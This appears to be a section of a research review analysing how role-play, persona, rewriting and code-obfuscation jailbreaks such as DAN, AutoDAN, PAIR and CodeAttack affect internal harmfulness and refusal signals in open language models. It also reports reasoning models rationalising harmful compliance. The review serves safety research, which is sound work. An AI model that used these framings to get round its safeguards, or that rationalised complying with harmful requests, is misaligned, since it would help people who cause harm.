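Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, looked for recognised harm and an added signal in the same prompts. They studied nine attacks on five open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using activations on the last token of the prompt. They defined two concepts by subtraction:

- The toxic concept is the difference between harmful prompts, with or without a jailbreak, and harmless prompts.
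- The jailbreak concept is the difference between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful prompts.

For each concept, they paired prompts at random, subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's, and used singular value decomposition to find the main direction the differences share. They then listed the words this direction makes more likely.

In Mistral 7B, Zhang and colleagues found that the toxic concept from plain harmful prompts was associated with words such as "caution" and "warning". For AutoDAN, the attack in their set that relies most clearly on role-play, the toxic concept was associated with "character", "persona", "caution" and "disclaimer", and the jailbreak concept with "character", "persona" and "imagined". They conclude that the models still recognise the harm, but that the jailbreak concept overrides this recognition.

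The toxic concept is hard to interpret because the subtraction can leave persona in it as well as harmfulness. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, one for harmfulness and one for persona. A harmless prompt gives (1, 0), a plain harmful one (9, 0) and a framed harmful one (9, 8). The framed toxic concept is then (9, 8) − (1, 0) = (8, 8), which is half persona. If the frame removed all recognition of harm, the framed prompt would give (1, 8) and its toxic concept would be (0, 8), which contains no harmfulness but would still be labelled "toxic". The persona component probably explains why "character" and "persona" appear in AutoDAN's toxic list.

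The warning words in that list suggest some harm signal survives, but at the last token they could equally reflect a reply about to begin with a disclaimer. User-written jailbreaks collected online gave a toxic list of "understood", "received" and "hell", with no warnings. The method also keeps only the direction of each difference, not its length, so the word lists don't measure how much a surviving harm signal has weakened.

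For three of the other eight attacks on Mistral 7B, the jailbreak concept gave words such as "sure" and "yes". These words express readiness to comply, which is close to the opposite of refusal and need not involve a persona.

### Suppressing the persona and amplifying refusal

To show that a persona signal has an effect separate from refusal, researchers need to change the two independently. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, did this in Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model that carries information from token to token in a running state instead of using a transformer's attention.

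Their refusal direction is the usual difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The persona direction is the change in activations when a role-play wrapper is added to a harmful prompt. The cosine between the two was −0.30, so the wrapper's effect was partly opposed to the refusal direction but mostly orthogonal to it.

Amplifying refusal was only partly effective. Applying the edit at several layers cut the success rate of the role-play attack from 81.5% to 30.0%. Of 200 replies, 169 now opened with a refusal or disclaimer, up from 13, but 28 visibly returned to the harmful task afterwards. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the model resumes the character from the prompt as it writes. The same edit cut the success rate to 5.0% for a prompt that dictates the start of the reply and to 16.5% for fictional framing. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute the difference to the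 persona.

They then tested each direction alone and both together at a single layer. The table gives attack success rates, including those from a later test of a stronger persona attack on Mistral 7B, a transformer.

| Change to the activations | Falcon-Mamba 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Amplify refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

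Suppressing the persona alone had almost no effect, which counts against the strict form of the view. If the persona were overriding a strong refusal signal, suppressing it should have restored refusal. The persona does make a difference once refusal is stronger. In Falcon-Mamba, the separate effects of the two edits add up to a fall of 45.5 points, to 36.0%, but the edits together lowered the rate to 17.5%. In Mistral, the separate effects would leave the rate at 76.0%, but the edits together lowered it to 5.0%.

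This fits the view that role-play framing both weakens refusal and adds a character that keeps pulling the reply back. The Mistral result comes from a single run, though, and on that model the combined edit was much less effective against the original role-play attack, lowering the attack's success rate from 86.0% to 51.0%.

### Why the cosine has the opposite sign in transformers

The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was +0.65 in Llama 3.1 8B and +0.74 in Mistral 7B. Taken literally, this would mean that the role-play wrapper pushes the models towards refusal, which is odd because the attack makes Mistral comply.

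Most of the difference between the transformers and the non-transformers comes from where Bosco and Srinivasan read the activations. Each part of a model computes an output and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. For Falcon-Mamba and the other non-transformers, they read the new output before it was added, at what they call the write site. For the two transformers, they read the residual stream, which contains everything earlier layers have added. When they read the transformers at the attention output instead, the cosines fell to between −0.11 and +0.17 across two persona attacks. Those values are still higher than the non-transformers' −0.30 to −0.49, so the architecture may account for part of the difference.

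The site also matters for steering. Removing the component along the persona direction also removes about 55% (0.74²) of a push along the refusal direction when the cosine is 0.74, but only about 1% when it is −0.11. This fits the result on Mistral, where the combined edit left attack success at 100% in the residual stream but cut it to 5.0% at the attention output. The geometry may not fully explain this, since steering with directions estimated in the residual stream also made some models write incoherent text, which the automated judge counted as compliance.

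### Whether these studies measured harm recognition

A persona signal is an alternative to the other two explanations only if it can account for compliance when role-play suppresses neither harm recognition nor the refusal response. Most of the studies did not measure enough to tell whether it can.

| Study | Persona measure | Measure of harm recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | distance from the default assistant | none in the main experiments |
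| Su and colleagues | projection onto an evil direction | none |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | toxic persona feature | none in the jailbreak test |
| Zhang and colleagues | jailbreak concept | toxic concept, mixed with the frame |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | direction added by the wrapper | probe trained on plain and framed prompts |

Bosco and Srinivasan come closest. Their edit normally runs only when a probe classifies the prompt as harmful. On the role-play attack, it reached 30.0% whether they applied it to every prompt or only to those the probe flagged, so the probe must have caught nearly all of the harmful ones. Falcon-Mamba's activations therefore still contained enough information to identify a harmful request inside the role-play framing. But the probe was trained on harmful and harmless prompts in jailbreak templates, so it may have learned a feature that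 persists under framing even if the model's usual harmfulness signal had weakened.

Their persona direction could also contain a loss of perceived harm. It is the difference between a framed harmful prompt and a plain one. Ball and colleagues built their jailbreak vectors the same way, and those vectors pointed against their harmfulness direction. The lowered-recognition view also predicts that the persona direction would have a negative cosine with a harmful-minus-harmless direction. Subtracting the same wrapper's effect on harmless requests would show how much of the persona direction is specific to harmful ones.

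The results from larger models are equally consistent with a persona that weakens refusal and one that weakens harm recognition. Activation capping, which stops activations from falling below a set level on the Assistant Axis, also lowered the rate of harmful answers. This is similar to resetting the persona number in the toy example, and it suggests that the character helps cause compliance. It does not show whether the persona weakened harm recognition. *HARC* reports that DAN, a well-known persona prompt, weakens refusal but leaves harm recognition intact. In that case, the persona would be a cause of weakened refusal rather than a competing explanation for compliance.

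## Whether the answer depends on the kind of framing and on where activations are read

*HARC* reports that the persona prompt DAN leaves harm recognition intact in Llama 3.1 8B, but Ball and colleagues found that persona prompts lowered the harmfulness score of Vicuna 13B. The studies used different models and prompts, so both may be right. They may also have measured different things, because what an activation contains depends on its token and layer.

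### The objection about token position

Zhao and colleagues argue that several earlier papers, including the 2024 version of Ball's study, read activations at a token that mostly encodes refusal. Those papers found that successful jailbreak prompts have activations much like those of harmless prompts, or far from the refusal direction. Either result could arise at the last template token because the model is about to answer both kinds of prompt, so neither shows that the jailbreak made the request look harmless to the model.

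Suppose this token carries a single number, which is 9 when the model is about to decline and 1 when it is about to answer. Plain harmful requests score 9 and harmless ones score 1, so the number looks like a measure of harm. A harmful request with a successful jailbreak scores 1 because the model is about to answer it. A researcher would then report that the request's perceived harmfulness had fallen by 8, although the number only tracks whether the model is about to decline.

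The objection applies most clearly to Lin and colleagues, who read activations at the last input token. It probably also applies to He and colleagues, who read activations at a last token too, and whose probe directions decoded into words such as "Sure" and "cannot". Neither study can distinguish a loss of harm recognition from a loss of refusal.

One of Lin's results doesn't fit the objection well, though. If the last token registered only the decision to refuse, failed jailbreaks should stay close to the refused requests. But on Llama 2 7B, failed PAIR prompts had moved more than halfway to the harmless centre, from a distance of 85.0 to 37.5. Either the refusal signal comes in degrees, or the last token also carries something else that rewriting changes, possibly perceived harm.

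It is less clear where Ball and colleagues read activations. They describe the position as the last instruction token, which sounds like the request position. But they repeated their analysis because Arditi and colleagues had found that the tags closing an instruction encode the decision to refuse, so their token is probably on or next to such a tag. In the repeat, they built the harmfulness vector differently, and the drop shrank in most models but did not disappear. The comparison still seems to use activations from the end of the instruction, so the objection weakens their result but does not remove it.

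### Drops at the request position

The same objection does not apply to a drop in harmfulness at the request position, and Zhao and colleagues found such drops themselves. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts answered by the model that had a harmfulness score above zero at the last token of the user's message.

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
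| Persuasive rewrite | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Prompt template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Plain request | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |

When activations are read at the same position and scored the same way, the result depends on the kind of framing. On the two Llama models, every template prompt still scored as harmful, but persuasive rewrites scored as harmless 58.4% of the time on one model and 35.0% on the other. Templates are the closest of these to role-play, so this supports the view that role-play weakens refusal while persuasion lowers harm recognition. On Qwen2, templates scored as harmless more often than persuasive rewrites did.

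The last row shows that on Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the unframed harmful requests that the models answered also scored as harmless. A score below zero alone therefore does not show that a frame lowered recognition. Zhao and colleagues also point out that zero is a convenient threshold and that the model's own boundary may lie elsewhere.

### Two meanings of "request position"

In a plain prompt, the harmful request ends where the user's message ends, but role-play can separate the two. Suppose a user sends a scene, then a harmful request, then instructions on how to answer. Chowdhury and colleagues read activations at the tokens of the request, which cannot reflect the instructions that follow. Zhao's team and *HARC* read them at the last token of the user's message, which in this prompt is the end of the instructions and comes after the whole frame.

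This changes what a gap between positions means. Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness and refusal at two positions separated only by template tokens. In the professional frames, the closing instructions also lie between the two positions. Chowdhury's team warn that their two positions receive different context, and call the loss a positional pattern rather than an identified mechanism.

Gemma 2 9B's template rejects system messages, so neither version of a prompt had one. For reversed AdvBench requests, the harmful–harmless contrast in this model kept 0.946 of its length at the request and 0.250 at the response start. The mismatch in system messages therefore cannot explain the gap in this model.

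None of these studies measured activations at all three positions (the request, the end of the message and the template) on the same role-play prompts. Neither camp has therefore tested whether the harmfulness reading stays high on the request but falls by the end of the message, which would mean that the closing instructions change how the model represents the request.

### Persona framing, rewriting and code

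*HARC*, a July 2026 preprint that mainly proposes a training method, makes the most direct comparison of framing types at matched positions. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers compared mean activations on 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary instructional conversations. They call the difference in means at the last token of the message the harmfulness direction, and the difference at the last template token the refusal direction.

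Both directions come from the same prompts and differ only in the token at which activations are read. Zhao's team instead built their refusal direction from prompts the model refused and prompts it accepted. The *HARC* refusal direction is closer to the 2024 method and may contain some harmfulness. AdvBench and UltraChat also differ in style, and matched requests would have cancelled that difference.

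The researchers then projected successful prompts from DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack onto the two directions. PAIR rewrites prompts automatically, and CodeAttack hides the request in a code-completion task.

In Llama at layer 27, plain harmful prompts projected strongly onto both the harmfulness and refusal directions, and harmless prompts projected onto neither. DAN prompts still projected onto the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction. PAIR prompts had a negative harmfulness projection but still projected onto the refusal direction. CodeAttack prompts projected onto neither and fell close to the harmless prompts.

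So each view seems to describe some attacks correctly. DAN fits the weakened-refusal view, while CodeAttack and the harmfulness reading for PAIR fit the lowered-recognition view.

The PAIR result is less convincing than it looks, because PAIR's rewrites, like the persuasive ones, may actually be milder. The researchers suggest the PAIR rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded questions. The reading is also among its most negative in the first few layers, where the network has done little processing, so part of it probably reflects vocabulary.

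The pattern is less clear in Qwen2.5 7B. CodeAttack again overlapped with the harmless prompts, but DAN and PAIR had moderate to high projections on both the harmfulness and refusal axes, with DAN nearer to the plain harmful prompts. In a separate layer-by-layer profile in the same paper, PAIR had a negative harmfulness projection in both models, which is hard to reconcile with the first result for Qwen. Refusal projections were weaker on Qwen for every attack.

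Because the plots contain only successful jailbreaks, with no failed DAN prompts for comparison, they can't show that DAN worked by removing the refusal projection. Chowdhury provides that control for professional frames by comparing reversed with retained refusals, but nobody has made the same comparison for DAN-style characters.

### A refusal signal that does not stop the answer

PAIR prompts can activate the refusal direction and still get an answer, which should not happen if the direction measures the state that makes a model decline.

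*HARC*'s explanation is that the prompt sets the model on a course towards compliance, and any refusal signal that appears during the answer comes too late to change it. The paper cites earlier work which found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Once a model has written a compliant opening, it tends to continue.

That explains refusal signals during the answer, but not the PAIR result on Llama, where the refusal projection is already active before the model writes anything. The researchers state as a general finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but their own PAIR result is an exception.

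At least two other explanations are possible. Declining may require the harmfulness signal as well as the refusal signal, in which case PAIR works by removing one of the two. Or the refusal direction may respond to something besides refusal, such as a sensitive topic, since it is computed from harmful and harmless prompts. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by raising only the harmfulness signal on PAIR prompts. If the model then refused, that would support the first explanation.

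### The layer matters too

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 and falls through layers 20 to 28, where the two are nearly orthogonal. A researcher reading activations at layer 12 would see harmfulness and refusal move together regardless of the framing's effect, and might conclude that the DAN prompt had lowered both.

This affects how far the other studies can be compared. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged their main scores over the last quarter of the layers, where the directions in Llama 3.1 8B are mostly far apart. Zhao's scores average over all layers, so they mix layers where the directions are close with layers where they are far apart. Ball and colleagues read Vicuna 13B at layer 20 of 40. *HARC* did not include Vicuna, so it doesn't show whether the directions are still close at that depth. If they are, some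 of the drop Ball and colleagues measured could reflect refusal, even at a well-chosen token.

Only Llama clearly shows this middle-layer peak. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with a modest rise in layers 13 to 19 and a sharper one at layer 28. So reading activations at a late layer is not reliable for every model.

The researchers also examined the directions in Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B. They chose the layer for each model using a score that rewards separation between harmfulness and refusal, so the separation they found is partly a result of that choice. Even so, they found the prompt-side directions more entangled in Mistral and Qwen than in Llama and Gemma, which seems inconsistent with the low cosines reported for Qwen. For these three models, they tested only the geometry of the directions, not the effects of the jailbreaks.

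### Harm recognition while the model writes

A model might fail to register harm in a disguised request and still register it in its own answer. To test this, the researchers behind *HARC* built a second pair of directions from the response, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply. Here h is the average activation for each kind, before they scale the result to length one:

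harmfulness in the response = h_harmful − h_harmless

refusal in the response = h_refused − h_harmful

Harmful replies were difficult to get because the models declined the requests, so the researchers removed the refusal direction from the activations and recorded the models' answers.

On both models, the replies to DAN and PAIR projected strongly onto both response directions and clustered with the ordinary harmful replies. In Llama, the harmfulness reading for PAIR was negative on the prompt but positive on the replies. Replies to CodeAttack also differed from harmless ones, but more weakly. Their refusal projection was negative in Llama's late layers and near zero in Qwen's. The researchers conclude that a model recognises harmful content as it produces it, even when it did not recognise the request as harmful.

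This finding deserves some caution because the harmfulness direction may partly track topic. It separates harmful text from harmless text, and one of the examples contrasts a reply about explosives with one about books on Roman history. The model's activations would differ between those topics whether or not they represented the difference as harm. The researchers also measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which favours strong readings.

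The refusal reading has a further problem that follows from the algebra. Suppose the average harmful reply lies a distance d from the average harmless one. Its displacement points exactly along the harmfulness direction, so its reading on the refusal direction, measured from the harmless average, is

d × cos(harmfulness in the response, refusal in the response)

At layer 27, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. If the average harmful reply has a harmfulness reading of 10, it must have a refusal reading of 2.7 in Llama and 6.9 in Qwen. A positive refusal reading during a harmful answer therefore comes partly from the overlap between the directions, and may not mean that the model is close to stopping.

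The prompt and response directions may also not track the same property. In Llama's late layers, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the response stay aligned, but in Qwen their cosine similarity is only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. So in Qwen, the strong reading during the answer could be a largely different signal rather than the return of one that the prompt had suppressed.

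These results still make it harder to separate the two views cleanly. A frame could lower harm recognition in the prompt without preventing it during the answer. A study of activations from the prompt alone would then find lowered recognition, while a study of activations from the answer alone would find it intact.

### Written reasoning that admits the risk

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make harm recognition easier to check. For example, Qin and colleagues describe role-play traces in which a model acknowledges a safety risk and still complies. The full title of their 2026 paper links this to moral disengagement, a term from psychology for the ways people excuse acts that break their own standards.

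Something similar happens without role-play. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models that, after further training on harmless reasoning tasks, use their own reasoning to get around their safety training. To find such cases, the researchers asked a judge model to mark sentences in the reasoning where the reasoning model clearly understands that a request is harmful but rationalises fulfilling it.

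Both findings favour the weakened-refusal view, since the model mentions the harm in its reasoning text and complies anyway. But reasoning text is weaker evidence of the model's internal state than activations are. The text is itself an output, shaped by the same training as the answer, and a model can learn to mention risk out of habit. In role-play, mentioning risk may also suit the character, as when an amoral adviser remarks that a plan is dangerous.

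A sentence that admits the risk shows at most that the model represented harm by the time it wrote that sentence. As with PAIR, the model could have recognized the harm only after it began writing.

Activations avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers can read them on the request before any reply exists, compare them with those for a matched harmless request, and alter them to see whether the answer changes. Written reasoning has the advantage that it can state explicitly that a request could injure people, whereas a projection needs interpreting. The two would be most useful together, for example to check whether traces that mention the risk follow prompts with high harmfulness readings.

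### Readings by framing type

The table lists the measurements for each kind of framing, but its refusal column mixes several measures, so those numbers are not comparable between rows. The best-supported pattern is that much of the harmfulness signal on the prompt remains under professional and persona frames while refusal weakens, though this is least consistent in Qwen models. There is no separate harmfulness measurement on the request's own tokens for nested fiction, which is central to role-play.

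| Framing | Study and models | Position read | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional role-play | Chowdhury and colleagues, three models of 7 to 9B | request tokens; template tokens | 0.75 to 0.80 of the contrast kept | 0.09 to 0.14 of the contrast kept |
| Unrestricted persona (DAN) | *HARC*, Llama 3.1 8B | end of message; template | high | low |
| Unrestricted persona (DAN) | *HARC*, Qwen2.5 7B | end of message; template | moderate to high | moderate to high |
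| Unrestricted persona (DAN) | *HARC*, both models | first 32 reply tokens | high | high |
| Persona prompts | Ball and colleagues, Vicuna 13B | end of instruction | lowered | not measured |
| Prompt templates | Zhao and colleagues, three 7 to 8B models | end of message; template | above zero in 100% of prompts on both Llamas, 53.5% on Qwen2 | generally below zero |
| Unrestricted persona (AutoDAN) | He and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | last token | safe in early layers, harmful in last layers | refusal head at 0.76 of its plain level |
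| Nested fiction | He and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | last token | safe at every layer | refusal head at 0.10 of its plain level |
| Nested fiction | none | request tokens | not measured | not measured |
| Persuasive rewriting | Zhao and colleagues, three 7 to 8B models | end of message; template | above zero in 41.6 to 75.0% of prompts | no figure given |
| Semantic rewriting (PAIR) | *HARC*, Llama 3.1 8B | end of message; template | negative | active |
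| Semantic rewriting (PAIR) | *HARC*, both models | first 32 reply tokens | high | high |
| Code obfuscation | *HARC*, both models | end of message; template | near harmless prompts | near harmless prompts |
| Code obfuscation | *HARC*, both models | first 32 reply tokens | moderate | negative in Llama's late layers, near zero in Qwen |

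## Whether a surviving harmfulness signal is a judgement of harm

Under professional and persona framing, much of the harmfulness signal on the prompt survives while refusal weakens. This alone does not show that the model still judges the request harmful and answers anyway, because the signal is only a number, the projection of the model's activations onto a direction. A judgement of harm would be a state that represents the request, in its context, as harmful and affects what the model does. A model in that state might decline, add a warning, or answer "yes" when asked whether the request could cause harm.

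Getting from the number to the judgement takes three premises:

1. The direction measures harm, and not a topic, a set of alarming words or a way of phrasing requests.
2. The framing could have lowered the reading, so a high reading is informative.
3. The model uses the signal, so changing it would change the model's behaviour.

Inferring from a low harmfulness signal that the model failed to recognise harm assumes that the request is as harmful within the role-play as outside it.

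### Probes that learn the data set

The main evidence against the premise that such a direction measures harm comes from probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activation in the last layer, with harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They tested the probes on data sets not used in training. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the probes whose harmful examples came from BeaverTailsEval.

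| Model | Training data sets (held-out part) | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

The probes missed most of the new harmful requests, and using larger models did not help. Probes on the first and middle layers failed in much the same way.

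Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. Accuracy rose to 82.7 to 100% when GPT-4o reworded the same innocent requests, so the probes had apparently learned how harmful requests in these sets are phrased. They had also learned vocabulary, since they classified as harmful 40 to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words. A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

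These results have two weaknesses. First, GPT-4o was told to use replacements that sound like the original words, which can produce odd sentences that a probe might flag because they are odd. Second, accuracy on a set that contains only harmful requests depends on the probe's threshold. If every unseen request scores somewhat lower than the training examples did, accuracy can fall almost to zero even though harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones.

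David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoided the threshold problem by measuring how well probes ranked malicious prompts above benign ones. They trained the probes on several data sets, tested them on one they had left out, and repeated this for each set that contained malicious prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC for HarmBench was about 0.81. It rose to 0.91 when they appended a short instruction telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign and read the activation at the end of that instruction. So probes can carry over to new data better than you would expect from the table.

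The appended instruction helped mainly because it asked for a classification, and its mention of malice made little difference. On average it raised the AUROC for Llama by 3.8 points, while an instruction to sort the input into classes called only "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6. Appending an unrelated fact did not help. The result was similar on Gemma 4 12B, but Qwen3.5 9B gained little from any version. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself.

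None of this shows that models lack a representation of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models whether a request was safe, the models were right 96.5 to 100% of the time. But the researchers asked only about requests from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where wording alone gives strong clues. The innocent rewrites would have been a harder test of whether the models understand harm.

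### What matched requests rule out

Several of the harmfulness directions in this debate come from unmatched data sets, so they are open to the same criticism. *HARC* subtracts UltraChat conversations from AdvBench requests, and Zhao and colleagues took ordinary harmless requests from Alpaca. A role-play prompt that contains an AdvBench request also contains its phrasing, so a direction that tracked phrasing could stay active inside the role-play frame even if the model did not represent the request as harmful.

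Grammar can also make a harmfulness reading too low. "Explain how to pick a lock" is a command, while "a burglar picks a lock" describes an act. Two of the four professional frames that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote present the request as something an adversary attempts. If a direction partly tracks commands, its reading could fall in those frames even though the request is just as harmful.

Their matched requests control for much of this, because each harmless counterpart keeps the topic, grammatical form and requested output of the harmful request. Even without independent validation, the counterparts are a much better control than unrelated instructions.

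Even closely matched harmful and harmless requests differ in the words that make one of them harmful. Those words appear in both the plain and the framed version of a request, and they start from the same embeddings in both, so some of the contrast on the request tokens should survive any frame. One control would be to measure retention for pairs that differ in a harmless way, such as a request about baking and one about knitting. If a frame also preserved 0.8 of that contrast, a retention of 0.8 for harm would be weak evidence that the model still judged the request harmful.

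To separate vocabulary from harm, researchers need requests that share an alarming word but differ in what they would lead to, such as killing a computer process and killing a person. Zhao's group has some evidence of this kind from harmless XSTest questions that models had declined. Their harmfulness score, read at the end of the message, correctly marked as harmless 100% of the questions declined by Llama 2 7B, 91.6% of those declined by Qwen2 7B and 78.5% of those declined by Llama 3 8B. A detector of alarming words would have done much worse. The harmless examples used to build the score included other XSTest questions, which may have helped, but on plain requests the score seems to reflect more than vocabulary. Zhao's group did not run the same check inside role-play frames.

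### Text after the request cannot change its reading

The models in these studies process text from left to right, so text that follows a request cannot change the activations on the request's tokens. If all of the framing came after the request, the harmfulness reading on those tokens would be the same as without the frame, and retention would necessarily be 1.

In the frames that Chowdhury and colleagues used, the closing instructions come after the request. Adding these instructions to a persona and a scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 29.7 percentage points, a little under half of the complete frame's effect, but did not change the activations on the tokens of any given request.

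Retention cannot measure that part of the effect, and the exact size of that part depends on the order in which you add the components. Chowdhury et al. acknowledge that preserved contrasts under closing instructions are partly to be expected from the architecture.

Retention is still useful, because any fall below 1 must come from changes to the text before the request, which for the Llama and Qwen models include the loss of the short system message. The late-layer scores of 0.75 to 0.80 on AdvBench therefore mean that placing a persona and a scenario before the request left most of the contrast in place. The scores don't measure the effect of the rules that follow the request.

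| Where the framing is | Can it change the reading on the request tokens? | What a high reading there shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | yes | the contrast survived text that could have weakened it |
| After the request | no | nothing about the framing |
| On both sides | only through the part before it | the contrast survived that part |

A language model cannot change its activations on tokens it has already processed, but it can form a revised representation on later ones. If it reassesses the request in light of the role-play rules, the reassessment has to appear on the tokens of the closing instructions and the template, which combine information from the request and the whole frame. A high harmfulness reading on the request's own tokens may therefore reflect how the model represented the request before it processed the rest of the prompt.

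Readings taken at the end of the user's message avoid this problem because the whole frame comes before that token. At that position, template prompts scored as harmful on both Llama models in Zhao's study, and DAN prompts kept a high harmfulness projection on Llama 3.1 8B in *HARC*. These results are therefore better evidence that the signal survives a complete frame, but weaker evidence that it measures harm, because the directions came from unmatched data.

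### Whether the model uses the signal

Even if the direction does measure harm and the role-play frame could have lowered the signal, the model might represent harm without using that information. In the small Qwen model, for example, the capitulation direction passed a significance test, but removing it had no effect on the model's answers.

For plain requests, there is some evidence that models use the harmfulness signal when deciding whether to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 8B decline harmless requests, and suppressing harm features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B cut the activity of refusal features by about half. The evidence is much weaker for requests inside a role-play frame. Chowdhury and colleagues made almost all of their edits at the response-start tokens, and their one test at the end of the request did not use a vector computed there.

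Removing the harmfulness signal from the request would not reveal much when the frame has already succeeded, because the model refuses only a few of those requests and refusal has almost no room to fall. The requests that the model still refuses inside the frame are more informative. If removing the harmfulness component from the tokens of those requests made the model answer, the signal must have been contributing to the refusals.

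Researchers could also increase the signal by adding the harmfulness direction to the request tokens of harmless requests at several strengths, both with and without the role-play frame. If a given strength made the model decline 60% of the plain requests but only 10% of the framed ones, the signal would have less influence on refusal inside the frame, as the weakened-refusal view predicts. This experiment would measure the loss of influence more directly than a comparison of projections does.

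On the weakened-refusal view, role-play framing weakens the link between harm recognition and refusal. The more it does so, the less the surviving signal affects the answer, and the less reason there is to call it a judgement. Justifying that term would require showing that the signal still influences something else, such as whether the model adds a warning, leaves out a dangerous step or answers "yes" when asked whether the request is harmful.

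### When a lower reading is correct

Some requests are less harmful in fiction. A user who directly asks for a message that will terrify a former partner wants to threaten a real person, while a user who asks for a villain's threatening speech to the hero of a play wants dialogue that threatens only a character. A harmfulness signal that is lower for the second request is responding correctly to the context.

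Working instructions are different because a reader can follow accurate, complete steps for making a weapon as easily from a character in a story as from a manual. The harmfulness signal should therefore stay high. It could reasonably fall if the story needed only a vague mention of a workshop and some chemicals, because the request would no longer be for instructions. The signal should also stay high for the defamatory article about a president's drug use, since readers may believe it regardless of which character supposedly wrote it.

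Chowdhury and colleagues apply a similar rule to replies. The rubric for their automated judge counts concrete help as harmful compliance even when the reply presents it as a third-person simulation or a report on an exercise. A later clarification adds that attack-related vocabulary alone does not count as harmful compliance.

The table gives made-up readings, from 0 to 10, for three kinds of signal.

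| Signal | Threat, plain | Threat, in fiction | Instructions, plain | Instructions, in fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 8 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Follows alarming words | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Falls in any fiction | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 |

The well-calibrated signal and the word detector give identical readings on the instructions. If an experiment puts only requests for harmful instructions into frames and the signal persists, that signal could therefore be a judgement of harm or a response to vocabulary. On the threats, the well-calibrated signal looks the same as one that falls in any fictional setting. Subtracting the fall for the instructions from the fall for the threat separates the well-calibrated signal from the other two. The result is 6 − 0 = 6 for the well-calibrated signal, 0 − 0 = 0 for the word detector and 6 − 6 = 0 for the signal that falls in any fiction.

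A signal that stays high for the villain's speech has a drawback too. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) introduced a benchmark called Moral RolePlay and found that leading models play kind characters well but are less convincing as villains, especially when the part requires deceit, manipulation or selfishness. The paper attributes this to a conflict with safety training and calls for methods that can distinguish generating harmful content from simulating a fictional antagonist. It studies only behaviour, so it does not show whether these models represent a villain's lines as harmful or have only learned to sound pleasant.

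Most of the evidence on lowered recognition comes from requests for harmful help. A lower harmfulness reading on such a request would usually be a mistake, unless a rewrite had softened the request itself.

### Asking about harm inside the role-play

Zhao and colleagues ran the reply inversion task, in which the model answers whether a prompt could cause harm, on plain requests. Running it inside a role-play frame could distinguish a judgement of harm from a high harmfulness signal with some other cause.

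The test could use the same left-to-right property that guarantees part of the persistence. A researcher would run the model on the whole framed prompt, store its state and make two copies. The researcher would then let the model answer as usual from one copy and add the question about harm to the other. Both start from the same activations, so the question cannot affect the answer it is meant to explain. David and Fomin add their classification instruction in a similar way, then discard it so that the reply to the user stays the same.

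Role-play that encourages compliance makes a model more likely to begin with words like "Certainly", which means "harmful" in this task. Such a frame could therefore raise the share of "harmful" answers through a general push towards agreement, and make it look as though harm recognition had survived. Replacing the answer words with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and swapping the labels' meanings in half of the trials, would remove that bias.

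The researcher would also ask the question twice, once to the character and once to the model outside its role. If the character calls the request safe but the model outside the role calls it harmful, the persona is shaping the answer, since the stored activations are the same in both cases.

The last step is to steer along the harmfulness direction at the request tokens and see whether the answer about harm changes. The table assumes that the character and the model outside its role give the same answer.

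| Answer about the framed request | Harmfulness reading | Effect of steering | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | high | subtracting the direction changes the answer to "harmless" | the judgement survives and depends on the signal |
| harmful | high | subtracting the direction changes nothing | the judgement survives but depends on something else |
| harmless | high | adding the direction changes nothing | the signal probably tracks topic or wording |
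| harmless | low | adding the direction changes the answer to "harmful" | the frame lowered harm recognition |

The test should include all four kinds of request from the fiction example. The right answer for the villain's speech is "harmless", so a model that labels everything in a dark story harmful would fail.

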